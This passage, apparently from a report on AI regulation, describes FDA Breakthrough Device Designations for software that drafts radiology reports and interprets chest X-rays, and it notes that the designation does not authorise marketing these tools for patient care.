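Meanwhile, the FDA is dealing with individual products. In late November 2026, Harrison.ai announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its software for drafting radiology reports had received this designation, which gives a developer closer contact with the FDA and priority in review. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners already had the designation for tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. The designation does not permit these companies to sell the software for patient care, so they still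 need the marketing authorisation that the X-ray laboratory would need.
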